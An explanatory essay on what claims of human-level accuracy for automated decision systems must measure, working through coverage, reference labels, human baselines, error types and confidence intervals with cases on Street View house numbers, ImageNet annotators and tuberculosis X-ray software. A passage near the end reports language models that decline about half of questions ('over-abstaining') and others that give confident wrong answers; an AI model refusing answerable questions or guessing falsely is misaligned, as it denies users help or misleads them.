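# Claims of human-level accuracy for automated decision systems, and what the comparison with people must measure

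## What a claim of human-level accuracy compares

An automated decision system is software that makes, or contributes to, a decision a person would otherwise make. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* tests whether the software assists or replaces human judgment. A program that recommends approving or refusing a benefit application meets this test, as does one that estimates the chance that a payment is fraudulent or selects job applicants for interview from their résumés. A program that only checks whether an applicant has turned 18 does not, because the age rule leaves nothing to judge. Software that follows rules officials wrote from experience can qualify, as can software that learns from examples. Automation is full when the system decides alone and partial when a person makes the final decision after seeing the system's score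 or recommendation. The guide concerns government offices, but its description also fits software that reads X-rays, removes posts from a social network or drives a car.

Developers of automated decision systems often claim human-level accuracy. Accuracy is the share of decisions that match the reference answers, and the error rate is one minus accuracy. The claim compares the system's accuracy with people's, so both must be measured, but often nobody has measured people's accuracy. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of tests for language models (the kind of AI that reads and writes text), counts 146 entries that compare models with people and 305 that do not. In medicine, *Artificial intelligence for early diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment* covers 71 studies, of which 8 compared a system directly with physicians.

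### The claim in full

Written out, the claim is a sentence with blanks:

> The system answered *this share* of *these inputs* and scored *X* against *these reference labels*. *These people*, working under *these conditions*, scored *Y* on the same inputs against the same labels.

The inputs, meaning the cases in the test, may be easier than those the system will meet in use. *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis* compares programs that look for the disease on chest X-rays. Most of them did significantly worse on people who had had tuberculosis before, so a test set with few such people would raise their scores. The people in the comparison should also face the same inputs as the system. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten English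 language-understanding tasks on which systems had outscored people. In one task, a set of yes-or-no reading questions called BoolQ, the systems had answered the whole test set, while the people had answered 100 questions, about 3% of it.

A system's coverage is the share of inputs it answers. If it declines unclear cases or passes them to a person, its score leaves out the cases it would most likely have gotten wrong. If the people it is compared with had to answer every case, the two scores are based on different sets of cases.

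A reference label is the answer recorded as correct, and its source varies. Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Computer‐Aided Detection Software in Tuberculosis Case Finding*, first scored a program on images that a panel of experts had annotated, whereas the comparison of 12 programs used the results of a molecular test for the bacterium. A program can match the experts' reading of an X-ray but not the laboratory result. Some labels are also plainly wrong, a problem called label noise. One BoolQ passage describes shower gel as an acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the recorded answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel is "true", so a person who reads the passage carefully and answers "false" is marked wrong.

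The system's score, X, depends on which attempts it includes. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI can build and improve AI agents, compares each human attempt with the mean of three successful builds by the system, which excludes any failed builds.

The human baseline is the measured performance of particular people under stated conditions. In one study of mild cognitive impairment, the language model GPT-4 reached 81% accuracy and three junior neurologists reached between 41% and 49%. Comparing GPT-4 with senior neurologists would require measuring their accuracy as well.

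The conditions people work under include time, pay, tools and fatigue. The two people who attempted each *AppSci-Bench* task had a soft limit of four hours and could use an AI programming assistant, so the "human" score there measures people with access to AI. Where researchers disclosed pay for the SuperGLUE tasks, it ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and Declerck and colleagues suspect that the lowest rate explains part of the gap between people and systems on the task that paid it. Reports seldom give such details. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on tests that combine images and language. Of the 49 reports with a human baseline, only one states a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, calls for more detail, including the number of people, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and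 any important difference between the human test and the AI test.

The human accuracy figure, Y, also depends on how the testers combine individual answers. If five people are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority vote is right 99% of the time. A system that is right 95% of the time is therefore more accurate than their average but less accurate than their majority vote.

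### Two kinds of error in 1,000 cases

Accuracy counts all errors equally, but a yes-or-no decision can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a "yes" where the reference label is "no", such as an alarm about a healthy patient. A false negative is a "no" where the label is "yes", such as a missed tumour. When prevalence, the share of inputs labelled "yes", is low, the mix of errors can change a great deal without changing accuracy. The table uses 1,000 invented cases, 20 of them labelled "yes", for a prevalence of 2%.

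| Who decides | Positives found | False negatives | False positives | Negatives cleared | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A system that always answers "no" | 0 | 20 | 0 | 980 | 98% |
| A careful person | 15 | 5 | 15 | 965 | 98% |
| A person who answers "yes" whenever in doubt | 20 | 0 | 20 | 960 | 98% |

Each row has 980 right answers. The system that always answers "no" uses no information about the case, and its accuracy is one minus the prevalence.

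If a false negative does ten times the harm of a false positive, the total harm is 200 units for the system that always answers "no", 65 for the careful person and 20 for the doubtful one. Where a "yes" sends someone to jail, a false positive might be the more harmful error. If it is ten times as bad, the totals become 20, 155 and 200, and the ranking reverses. Equal accuracy means equal performance only if the two kinds of error do the same harm, or if both sides make them in the same proportion.

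Cao and colleagues compared a program called JF CXR-1 with local radiologists at detecting tuberculosis in township health centres in China. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* (Wadie, Zakher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 20 studies, gives the counts. Of 3,705 people, 76 had tuberculosis according to the reference labels. The radiologists found 25 of the 76 and correctly cleared 3,604 of the other 3,629, for an accuracy of 97.9%. A system that classified everyone as free of tuberculosis would have had the same accuracy. The program found 70 of the 76 and correctly cleared 3,431 of the others, for an accuracy of 94.5%.

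On accuracy alone, JF CXR-1 fell below human level and below a rule that ignores the X-ray. But it detected 45 more people with tuberculosis, while producing 173 more false positives, a little under four for each extra patient detected. Many health services would probably accept those false positives, because tuberculosis is infectious and a further test can confirm it.

Prevalence decides which side accuracy favours. Call the share of positives that a reader finds *s* (the usual name is sensitivity), the share of negatives that the reader clears *c* (specificity), and the prevalence *p*. Then

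accuracy = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *c*.

At a prevalence of 2%, accuracy depends almost entirely on *c*, where the radiologists were better. If *s* and *c* stayed the same in a group where half the people had the disease, the program would score 93% and the radiologists 66%. The two would be level at a prevalence of about 7%. (In practice *s* and *c* would shift somewhat, since a sicker group has more obvious cases.) This dependence on prevalence is a good reason to follow the recommendation in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) to report patterns of false positives and false negatives alongside accuracy.

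### Three meanings of "human-level"

Developers use "human-level accuracy" for three different claims. One is that the system equals an average person. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, also uses the average as the baseline and calls scores above the average human accuracy on a test "superhuman". The meaning of such a comparison depends on which people are included in the average. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They rank a system by the percentage of that sample it outperforms, so a system above the median outperforms at least half the sample.

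Few existing baselines come from such a sample. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) note that AI researchers tend to test whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or online workers. Romero and colleagues propose dropping the labels "average person" and "expert" and grading each question by the share of the world's population that could answer it. Nobody has tested the world's population, so they use a language model to estimate that share from the results of narrower groups. The human side of the comparison then depends partly on the model's estimate.

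Another claim is that the system equals an expert. This is the more natural standard for skilled work, since an average person cannot read an X-ray, but experts also differ from one another. Of the 12 tuberculosis programs, six performed on par with an expert reader, and one more matched only a reader of intermediate experience. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025) pooled studies of language models as diagnosticians that had appeared by June 2024. Non-expert physicians were 0.6 percentage points more accurate than the models, a difference that chance could easily explain, while expert physicians were 15.8 points more accurate. Those models are long out of date, but the same results could have supported both a developer's claim that they were "on par with physicians" and a critic's claim that they were clearly worse.

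For a hospital or public agency, the most important claim is that the system is good enough to replace the existing process. In the Chinese townships, that process relied on local radiologists, who missed two in three sick patients. A program could be much less accurate than the country's best chest specialists and still find more of the sick than those radiologists did. But a system that equals one expert may be a poor substitute for a process in which a second expert checks the first, or in which people can appeal. Where automation is partial, the comparison should be between the officer with the system and the officer without it.

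A test score cannot settle whether a system can replace people. Burnell and colleagues propose a set of tests, but they insist that anyone who deploys a system must also evaluate it in the actual workflow. Such evidence is scarce. None of the 20 studies in the review by Wadie and colleagues measured whether patients fared better.

### How exact a score is

Any measured score is an estimate, because another sample of cases would have given a slightly different one. A confidence interval is the range of true values compatible with the measured score, given the sample size. Most studies use a 95% interval, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 samples. For a score *a* on *n* cases, the interval extends roughly 1.96 × √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*) to either side, so halving its width takes four times as many cases. JF CXR-1 found 92.1% of the 76 people with tuberculosis,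 and Cao and colleagues report an interval from 86.0% to 98.2%. It correctly cleared 94.5% of the 3,629 people without the disease, and because that sample is much larger, the interval is only about one and a half percentage points wide.

Human scores are often less precise than system scores, because people's time costs money and so they are tested on fewer cases. The human score on BoolQ is 89.0%, from 100 questions. The formula gives an interval from about 83% to 95%, which includes the 92.4% scored by the best of the five leading systems that Declerck and colleagues list. A proper test of the gap between two scores has to allow for the uncertainty in both. The 0.6-point difference between language models and non-expert physicians has an interval from 14.5 points in the models' favour to 15.7 points in the physicians' favour. The data don't show a difference, but the interval is also much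 too wide to show that the two are equally accurate. Intervals of this kind don't allow for wrong labels or an odd choice of people, because the formula uses only the score and the number of cases.

### Eight cases

Each of the eight cases that follow illustrates a blank in the sentence, a part of the comparison that decided the result. The case on reading house numbers in photographs concerns coverage, because a system that can decline inputs may have its accuracy measured only on the ones it answers. The case on naming objects in photographs concerns the choice of people, because one person set the baseline. The case on answering questions about images concerns the conditions under which people work. The case on choosing the sense of a word concerns the reference labels, some of which are wrong.

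Breast cancer screening also raises a question about the reference labels, but its labels come from what later happens to the patient rather than from another reader's opinion. Predictions of reoffending and decisions about bail show how the comparison changes when only some inputs have labels, because a court learns whether a defendant reoffends on release only if it releases the defendant. For content moderation and a "robot lawyer", the question is whether X and Y exist at all, since developers made the claims without publishing a measurement. For driverless cars, the question is whether the inputs match. Their record is a crash rate over the miles they drive, and a fair comparison needs the crash rate of human drivers on similar roads in similar conditions.

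## Reading house numbers: accuracy on the inputs a system chooses to answer

Google's Street View cars photograph buildings and record the position of each photograph, so Google can use a legible house number to put that address on its map. *Street Number Transcription with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues, 2013) describes a neural network (a program that learns from labelled examples) that reads these numbers. By then it had transcribed close to 100 million of them worldwide "at operator level accuracy", where the operators were people who typed in house numbers by hand. MIT Technology Review's *How Google Cracked House Number Identification in Street View* (2014) opened by calling the network "just as good as human operators".

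Goodfellow and colleagues put human accuracy at 98%. On a public test set, their network read 96.03% of the house numbers correctly. It reached 98% only after the team discarded its least confident answers, which left answers for 95.64% of the images. On Google's own harder collection of images, from more than 12 countries, the team had to discard more answers to reach 98%.

| Test images | Coverage | Accuracy on answered inputs |
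|---|---|---|
| Public set | 100% | 96.03% |
| Public set | 95.64% | 98% |
| Google's own | 100% | 91% |
| Google's own | 89% | 98% |
| Google's own | 83% | 99% |

An answer counts as correct only if every digit is right, because people using a map that shows 1500 instead of 1600 would go to the wrong building.

Later in its article, MIT Technology Review mentioned that the 98% applied to about 95% of the images, which is the coverage on the public set. The 89% coverage on Google's own images is probably more relevant to the 100 million numbers in the claim. Neither figure includes house numbers that Google failed to find in the street scene, because the network received only images already cropped around a number.

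### How a confidence threshold works

For each cropped image, the network estimates the probability of each length (zero to five digits, or more than five) and, for each position, the probability of each digit from 0 to 9. The probability of a full house number is the probability of its length multiplied by the probabilities of its digits. The network returns the most probable number and uses that probability as its confidence score.

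In a made-up example, a network reads a photograph of the number 700. It assigns a probability of 0.99 to the number having three digits, 0.99 to the 7, 0.98 to the first 0 and 0.97 to the last 0. Multiplying these gives its confidence in the whole reading, about 0.93. If a branch hides part of the last digit and that probability drops to 0.60, the confidence drops to about 0.58. With a threshold of 0.9, the system keeps the first reading and discards the second.

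To choose the threshold, engineers can rank a set of labelled images by confidence and work down the list for as long as at least 98% of the answers so far are correct. The confidence at which they stop is the threshold, and the share of images above it is the coverage at 98% accuracy. The wrong answers should be near the bottom of the list, but a confidence of 0.93 doesn't have to mean that 93% of such answers are correct. The threshold will give 98% accuracy on new photographs only if they resemble the labelled ones.

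The gaps this leaves are tolerable in a map. Street View may have photographed the same house number many times, so a building can get its address from another image. If the system discarded 11% of images at random, it would miss about one in 750 buildings with three photographs each. The real rate must be higher, because a broken sign is hard to read in every photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues add that Google can fill the remaining gaps later with a better network, or pay people to read the difficult images. They consider a wrong address worse than a missing one, because it leads a user to the wrong place.

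In the table, raising accuracy from 98% to 99% on Google's own images lowers coverage from 89% to 83%. Per 100 images, the system loses about five correct answers and avoids one wrong answer. The stricter threshold makes sense if a wrong address does more than about five times the harm of a missing one.

### The images the system discarded

The published figures also show how well the network would have done on the images it skipped. Call its overall accuracy *A*, its coverage *c*, its accuracy on answered inputs *a* and its accuracy on discarded inputs *d*. Then

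*A* = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *d*.

For the public set, *d* is (0.9603 − 0.9564 × 0.98) / 0.0436, or about 53%, so the network was wrong on nearly half of the discarded images. The threshold worked as intended, since these images were only 4.36% of the total but accounted for about half of the network's errors.

The 53% is approximate because Goodfellow and colleagues chose a separate stopping point in training for each measure, so the network that scored 96.03% may differ slightly from the one that reached 95.64% coverage. If the second network had an overall accuracy of 95.9%, its accuracy on the discarded images would be 50%. The same calculation for Google's own images gives about a third, but it uses figures rounded to whole percentages, so the actual accuracy could be anywhere from about 27% to 41%.

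### People on the same images

The 98% for people comes with no coverage figure, so it presumably includes the hard images, which the network's 98% leaves out. A fair comparison requires people's accuracy on the 95.64% of images that the network answered, which Goodfellow and colleagues don't report.

Suppose people get 75% of the discarded images right. To score 98% overall, they must score (0.98 − 0.0436 × 0.75) / 0.9564, or about 99.05%, on the images the network answered. Their error rate on those images is then about 0.95%. The network's is 2%, about twice as high, even though the images were selected to suit it.

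The result depends on the assumed 75%, so the next table varies that figure. Its last column gives the accuracy of a combined process, in which the network answers what it can and people read the rest.

| People's accuracy on discarded images | People's accuracy on answered images | Network plus people |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 100% | 96.1% |
| 75% | 99.05% | 97.0% |
| 90% | 98.4% | 97.7% |
| 98% | 98% | 98.0% |

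The top row is the extreme case, in which people make all their mistakes on the discarded images. People and the network are equally accurate only in the bottom row, where the discarded images are no harder than average for people.

Netzer, Wang and colleagues, who built the public test set in 2011, provide some evidence on that in *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*. They tested people on single digits that their best program had misread. People got 82% right when the digits were at most 25 pixels tall, 90% at 26 to 50 pixels, 96% at 51 to 75 pixels, and all of them above that. Half of the digits in the set are 28 pixels or shorter, so the smaller sizes matter most. The program was much weaker than Google's later network, and a whole number is harder to read than one digit. Still, the digits the program misread were harder than average for people, which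 makes the bottom row of the table unlikely.

The combined process does worse than people alone in every row but the last. Handing the discarded images to people cannot fix this, because people would have read those images anyway. Accuracy changes only on the images the network answers, where it replaces people who are more accurate. The change equals the coverage multiplied by the gap in accuracy between the system and people on the answered inputs. Here it is 0.9564 × (98% − 99.05%), a loss of about one percentage point. The same calculation applies when a hospital passes its uncertain scans to radiologists.

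Goodfellow later described a better rule in *Practical methodology*, a chapter of the textbook he co-wrote, *Deep Learning*. If the system is less likely than a person to read a photograph correctly, a person should read it. This rule applies to each image, whereas the 98% target is an average over all the answered images and can hide poor results near the threshold. On Google's own images, raising coverage from 83% to 89% adds 6% of the images, and the system reads only about 84% of those correctly. If people read them more accurately than that, the rule would leave them to people, and coverage would be 83%.

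### What Google needed from the system

The engineers building the map were open about the threshold. In the abstract of their 2013 paper, they limit the comparison with operators to "specific operating thresholds", and in the paper they ask other researchers to publish coverage at 98% accuracy alongside the usual score. According to *Practical methodology*, the project fixed accuracy at 98% from the start because an inaccurate map has little value, then aimed to raise coverage to 95%.

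The team used this measure to decide what to improve. When coverage was stuck below 90%, they looked at the training images that the network got wrong with the most confidence. Most had been cropped too tightly, so that "1849" might appear as "849". Wider crops raised coverage by ten percentage points.

Netzer and colleagues explain that few addresses in most countries had coordinates of their own, so maps estimated the other positions from neighbouring addresses. For most buildings, the network therefore replaced an estimate rather than a careful operator's reading. People could not have read every photograph, since the collection held more than 80 billion images, according to Ibarz and Banerjee (2017) in *Updating Google Maps with Deep Learning and Street View*. They credit the system with improving the location of over a third of the world's addresses, and of more than 90% in Brazil. *Practical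 methodology* adds that the system was faster and cheaper than human transcription.

A user of the map sees only the answers the system kept. Per 100 images in the public set, the network would add 1.9 wrong numbers to the map and leave 4.4 images unread. People reading all 100 images at 98% accuracy would add 2.0 wrong numbers. If the 98% for people is right, the addresses on the map are as reliable as if operators had typed them in. Google needed that reliability, but achieving it is a weaker claim than saying the network reads as well as an operator.

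### Where the 98% for people comes from

Even the weaker claim depends on a reliable figure for human accuracy. Goodfellow and colleagues write that 98% "roughly corresponds to human accuracy" and later describe it as the performance of human operators. They cite no source for the figure and describe no test of operators.

Netzer and colleagues had earlier estimated that people would read 98.0% of the digits in their test set correctly, but this was a different task. "A few of the authors" looked at single digits cropped from house numbers, without the neighbouring digits. The team doesn't report how many people took part, how many digits they read, or a margin of error. It is unclear whether this estimate has any connection with the 98% for operators.

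The two figures can't both describe the same skill in any simple way. If a person reads each digit correctly 98% of the time and the errors are independent, they will read a two-digit number correctly about 96% of the time, a three-digit number 94% (0.98³), and a five-digit number 90%. To read three-digit numbers with 98% accuracy, they would need about 99.3% on each digit. But errors aren't fully independent, because blur tends to affect all the digits of a sign together, which leaves more numbers with no errors. A whole sign also has clues that a single digit lacks, such as a shared typeface. People's real accuracy on whole three-digit numbers is therefore probably above 94%.

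In a footnote, Netzer and colleagues also report that human performance on whole house numbers "is reaching 100%". They explain that a number entered the data set only if two people had transcribed it correctly. The near-perfect score therefore results from how they built the set, which leaves out numbers that people couldn't read or disagreed about, much as a system's threshold leaves out the inputs it doesn't answer.

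Whether the network matches people depends on which of these figures is used. If people score 94%, the network would be more accurate at 96.03%, even without a threshold. If people score close to 100%, the network is less accurate than they are, even on only the images it answered. The reference labels for Google's own images are a further problem, because they are operators' transcriptions and some are wrong.

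### Error at every level of coverage

A risk–coverage curve plots the error rate on answered inputs, which researchers call selective risk, against coverage. It covers every threshold, while a single pair of numbers, such as 98% accuracy at 95.64% coverage, describes only one. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) traces the curve to 2010 work by El-Yaniv and Wiener. Three points on the curve are known for Google's own images: an error rate of 1% at 83% coverage, 2% at 89% and 9% at 100%.

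To draw the whole curve, researchers sort the test answers from most to least confident, then compute the error rate for the top answer, the top two, and so on through the full list. If the confidence scores are useful, the curve stays low for most of its length and rises towards full coverage. The error rate is about the same at every level of coverage if the scores are worthless, because the system discards right and wrong answers alike.

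Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, where lower is better. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) credits this measure to Geifman, El-Yaniv and a colleague in 2018. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains that the area is the average error rate over all levels of coverage, which is the error rate to expect if someone picked the coverage at random, though people who run real systems don't pick it that way.

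The average can obscure differences between systems. In an invented example, two systems answer the same ten questions. System A makes one mistake, on its fourth most confident answer, while System B makes four, on its four least confident answers.

| Coverage | Error rate of A | Error rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 60% | 17% | 0% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 100% | 10% | 40% |
| Average over all ten levels | 11.0% | 11.3% |

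The averages are almost equal, but most users would prefer one system to the other. For a map that can do without 40% of the images, B makes no mistakes and A makes some. When the system has to read every image, B makes four times as many mistakes as A.

A's single mistake counts so heavily because it comes early in the list and raises the error rate at every later level. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) gives the exact weight of an error as −ln(1 − *G*), where *G* is the share of answers with lower confidence. The weight is 0.11 for an error that ranks above 10% of the answers, 0.69 for one at the median, and 2.3 for one that ranks above 90%. The most confident of these three errors therefore counts about 22 times as much as the least confident, regardless of the harm each would do in practice.

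*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* argues that selective risk is the wrong quantity to average over thresholds. It also criticises a common correction, which subtracts the area under the curve that a perfect ranking of the same answers would give. The remainder should measure only how well the system ranks its answers, but several studies have found that it still changes with overall accuracy. Another objection is that the curve usually counts all errors alike, as accuracy does.

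The area can even depend on how results from separate rounds of testing are combined. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) evaluates programs that look for abnormal cells, using five rounds of training and testing on different parts of the data. Averaging the five areas can give an appreciably different value from pooling all the answers and drawing a single curve, because a confidence of 0.9 may mean different things in different rounds.

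*When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), on software that identifies molecules from their mass spectra, reports the area but adds coverage at a chosen error rate, much as Google's engineers did. It reports coverage for a range of target error rates and checks on separate data that the actual error rate stays within the target. Coverage is more informative than the area for someone deciding whether to use a system, because it shows how much work the system can take over at an acceptable error rate.

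### Language models that can decline

A language model that lacks the information to answer a question can likewise decline to answer or produce a plausible answer that may be false. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, points out that a test with no penalty for wrong answers rewards models for attempting every question, since a guess can raise the score but can't lower it.

The firm's own test, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), penalises wrong answers. The current version has 3,000 private questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and models answer without tools such as web search. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports accuracy over all questions and a net score, in which each wrong answer cancels a correct one. A guess therefore raises the expected net score whenever it is more likely to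 be right than wrong, which is a far looser standard than a map needs.

The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which could more plainly be called a "guess rate". It is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, rather than declining or answering only in part, out of all those it fails to answer correctly. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put it at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort settings. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had a rate of 50% in October. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) had measured a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy.

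A guess rate of 59% means that a model answers wrongly on 59% of the questions it does not get right. The rate leaves out the questions it gets right, so it is not the share of the model's answers that are wrong. With accuracy *A* and guess rate *g*, the model answers wrongly on *g* × (1 − *A*) of all questions. If partial answers count as declined, its coverage is *A* + *g* × (1 − *A*), and its accuracy on answered inputs is *A* divided by that coverage.

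Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives enough figures to work this out for three models: two Gemini models from Google and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic. The accuracy of Opus follows from its net score of 48 and its guess rate, and the last two columns follow from the formulas.

| Model | Accuracy on all questions | Guess rate | Coverage | Accuracy on answered inputs |
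|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 50% | 83% | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 63% | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 50% | 96% |

The models' order reverses between the second column and the last. Opus gives the most correct answers, but about one in five of its answers is wrong. Argon is wrong in about one of every 24 answers, but it answers only half the questions. A developer could advertise either model as more accurate. A comparison with people could also go either way, depending on whether the people were allowed to say "I don't know".

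Each row is also only one point on a risk–coverage curve. Opus might match Carbon's 93% if it declined its least certain answers, provided those are the answers most likely to be wrong. To find out, testers would need a confidence score for every answer.

Older models show how declining to answer affects the rate of false answers when knowledge is equal. *KGHaluBench* (2026) asks models about people, places and other entities, and first checks whether each response fits the entity's description. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, both passed this check on 38.8% of the questions. Llama declined about 31% and gave false descriptions on 30%, while Gemma declined under 3% and gave false descriptions on about 59%. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined much more often, each turning down about half the questions. *KGHaluBench* calls this over-abstaining and recommends that a model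 that declines at least tell the user where to find a reliable answer.

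## Naming objects in photographs: a baseline set by one person

Goodfellow and colleagues described no test behind their 98% accuracy figure for people. Researchers did test people on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and published the details. The human error rate they reported, 5.1%, came from one person, and developers then treated it as the level to beat.

An annual image-recognition contest based on ImageNet began in 2010. From 2012, contestants had about 1.2 million photographs for training, 50,000 for checking progress (the validation set) and 100,000 for the final test, whose labels the organisers kept secret. Each photograph has one reference label out of 1,000 classes, which include "cowboy boot" and more than 100 breeds of dog. To build the collection, the organisers searched the web for each class by name and asked online workers whether the object was in the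 picture. A contestant's system made five guesses per photograph and was scored as correct if any matched the label.

### The two annotators

In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) compared the winner of the 2014 contest, Google's GoogLeNet, with a person. They built a web page that showed a test photograph next to a list of 1,000 classes, with related classes grouped together and 13 example photographs for each class. The person could scroll or search the list and had to pick five classes.

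Untrained people found this extremely hard, mostly because they didn't know the right class was on the list. So the team relied on two annotators who had practised, A1 and A2.

| | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|
| Practice images | 500 | 100 |
| Test images | 1,500 | 258 |
| Errors | 76 | 31 |
| Error rate | 5.1% | 12.0% |
| GoogLeNet's error rate on the same images | 6.8% | 5.8% |

A1 averaged one image a minute, so the test took about 25 hours. A1 was presumably Andrej Karpathy, a co-author of the study, who writes that people jokingly call him "the reference human for ImageNet".

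About half of A2's errors came from overlooking the right class in the list. A1 made 18 of 76 errors this way and another 28 by confusing similar classes, mainly animals. Without those 18 errors, A1's error rate would have been 3.9% instead of 5.1%, so the 5.1% partly measures how well one person had learned the list.

The choice of person also determines when machines reached "human level". GoogLeNet still had a higher error rate than A1 in 2014. But in 2013, the best system trained only on the contest's own data already had an error rate of 11.7%, slightly below A2's 12.0%.

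Two people together can also do better than either alone. A1 and A2 both labelled 204 of the images, and at least one of them was right on all but five. That is an error rate of 2.4%, half of GoogLeNet's 4.9% on the same images. This is a best case, because it assumes that someone always knows which of the two to believe, but it shows that they often made different mistakes.

### The claim of 2015

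A few months later, in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers: Surpassing Human-Level Performance on ImageNet Classification*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) reported an error rate of 4.94% for six neural networks working together. They called it the first published result to surpass human-level performance on this task. They added that this doesn't make machine vision better than human vision in general, because machines still misidentified everyday objects that any person would recognise.

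The claim rests on a lead of 0.16 percentage points over A1. The standard error of A1's error rate, the square-root term in the confidence interval formula, is √(0.051 × 0.949 / 1,500), or 0.57 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 4.0% to 6.2%. The lead is less than a third of that standard error, so it is no evidence that the networks were better than even this one person.

An error rate of 4.94% on 1,500 images is 74 errors, and A1 made 76, so the lead is only two images. Russakovsky and colleagues had found about five wrong reference labels among those images, more than enough to account for the difference. A1 would have had to label more than 70,000 images, about 1,200 hours of work, to narrow A1's margin of error to 0.16 points.

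Even a perfectly measured A1 would still be one person, and A2's error rate was almost seven points higher.

### Comparing two scores on the same images

Kaiming He and colleagues compared a score on 100,000 images with a score on 1,500. A1 and GoogLeNet labeled the same 1,500 images, which allows a more precise comparison. Russakovsky and colleagues published the counts.

| | GoogLeNet right | GoogLeNet wrong |
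|---|---|---|
| A1 right | 1,352 | 72 |
| A1 wrong | 46 | 30 |

The 1,352 images that both got right and the 30 that both got wrong don't help to decide who is better. That leaves 118 images on which exactly one of them was right. If A1 and GoogLeNet were equally accurate, each of these would be like a coin toss, and A1 should win about 59. A1 won 72. The usual measure of how surprising this is, called *z*, divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum:

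*z* = (72 − 46) / √(72 + 46) ≈ 2.4.

If A1 and GoogLeNet were equally accurate, McNemar's test would give a value beyond 1.96 in either direction only 5% of the time, and one beyond 2.4 less than 2% of the time. The test supports the conclusion that A1 was better at this task.

Russakovsky and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a test for two separate samples, which gives a *z* of only about 2.0. That test ignores that some photographs are hard for both the person and the system. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on about five images, but both were wrong on 30. A sample with unusually many hard photographs therefore lowers both scores, and most of that effect cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. A test for separate samples doesn't account for this, so it makes the difference look less certain than it is.

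The same calculation for A2 gives the opposite result. A2 alone was right on 8 images and GoogLeNet alone on 24, so *z* is 2.8 in GoogLeNet's favour. GoogLeNet was significantly worse than one trained person and significantly better than another. A paired test can show whether GoogLeNet or a particular person is more accurate on photographs like these, but it can't show that the person is representative of people in general.

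### What each way of scoring rewards

The 5.1% and the 4.94% are both top-5 error rates, meaning five guesses were allowed for each photograph. Top-1 accuracy, the more common score today, counts only the first guess. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, argue that neither score measures anything meaningful and use a third, multi-label accuracy. It allows one guess but accepts any class that is in the photograph.

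Two examples show the difference. One photograph is labeled "desk" but also shows a monitor. The other, which is invented, shows a box turtle, one of five kinds of turtle among the 1,000 classes.

| Guesses | Top-1 | Top-5 | Multi-label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk photograph: "monitor" first, "desk" not in the five | wrong | wrong | right |
| Box turtle: "mud turtle" first, then the other four turtles | wrong | right | wrong |

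Under top-5 scoring, a contestant can get credit for listing every similar class without being able to tell them apart. Across the 72 models Shankar and colleagues tested, multi-label accuracy was typically 7.4 points lower than top-5 accuracy and 8.9 points higher than top-1 accuracy.

Top-1 scoring rewards guessing which of several objects in a photograph the label names. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of photographs labelled "desktop computer", which usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, each of which has its own class. Picking one of the correct classes at random would match the label about 30% of the time, but one leading network matched it 71% of the time because it had learned from the training photographs which object the label tends to name. A person looking at the same photograph has little reason to say "desktop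 computer" rather than "monitor", and under top-1 scoring would often be marked wrong for a correct answer.

### Five people and a fresh test set

Shankar and colleagues spent a year on their comparison. First, three of them, labellers A, B and C, reviewed 40,683 photographs and judged every top prediction that any of the 72 models had made about them, 182,597 in all. They found that 18.2% of the photographs in ImageNet's own validation set had more than one correct label.

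After a break of six months, these three and two new labellers, D and E, trained for the test on other photographs. They practised telling apart kinds of terrier, monkey and insect with immediate feedback, wrote a guide to 431 classes and got help from an experienced dog-show judge. Each then labelled 2,000 photographs, with the guide and 100 example photographs per class at hand. The median time was 26 seconds per image. The team then reviewed the labellers' answers mixed with answers from models, without knowing which were which.

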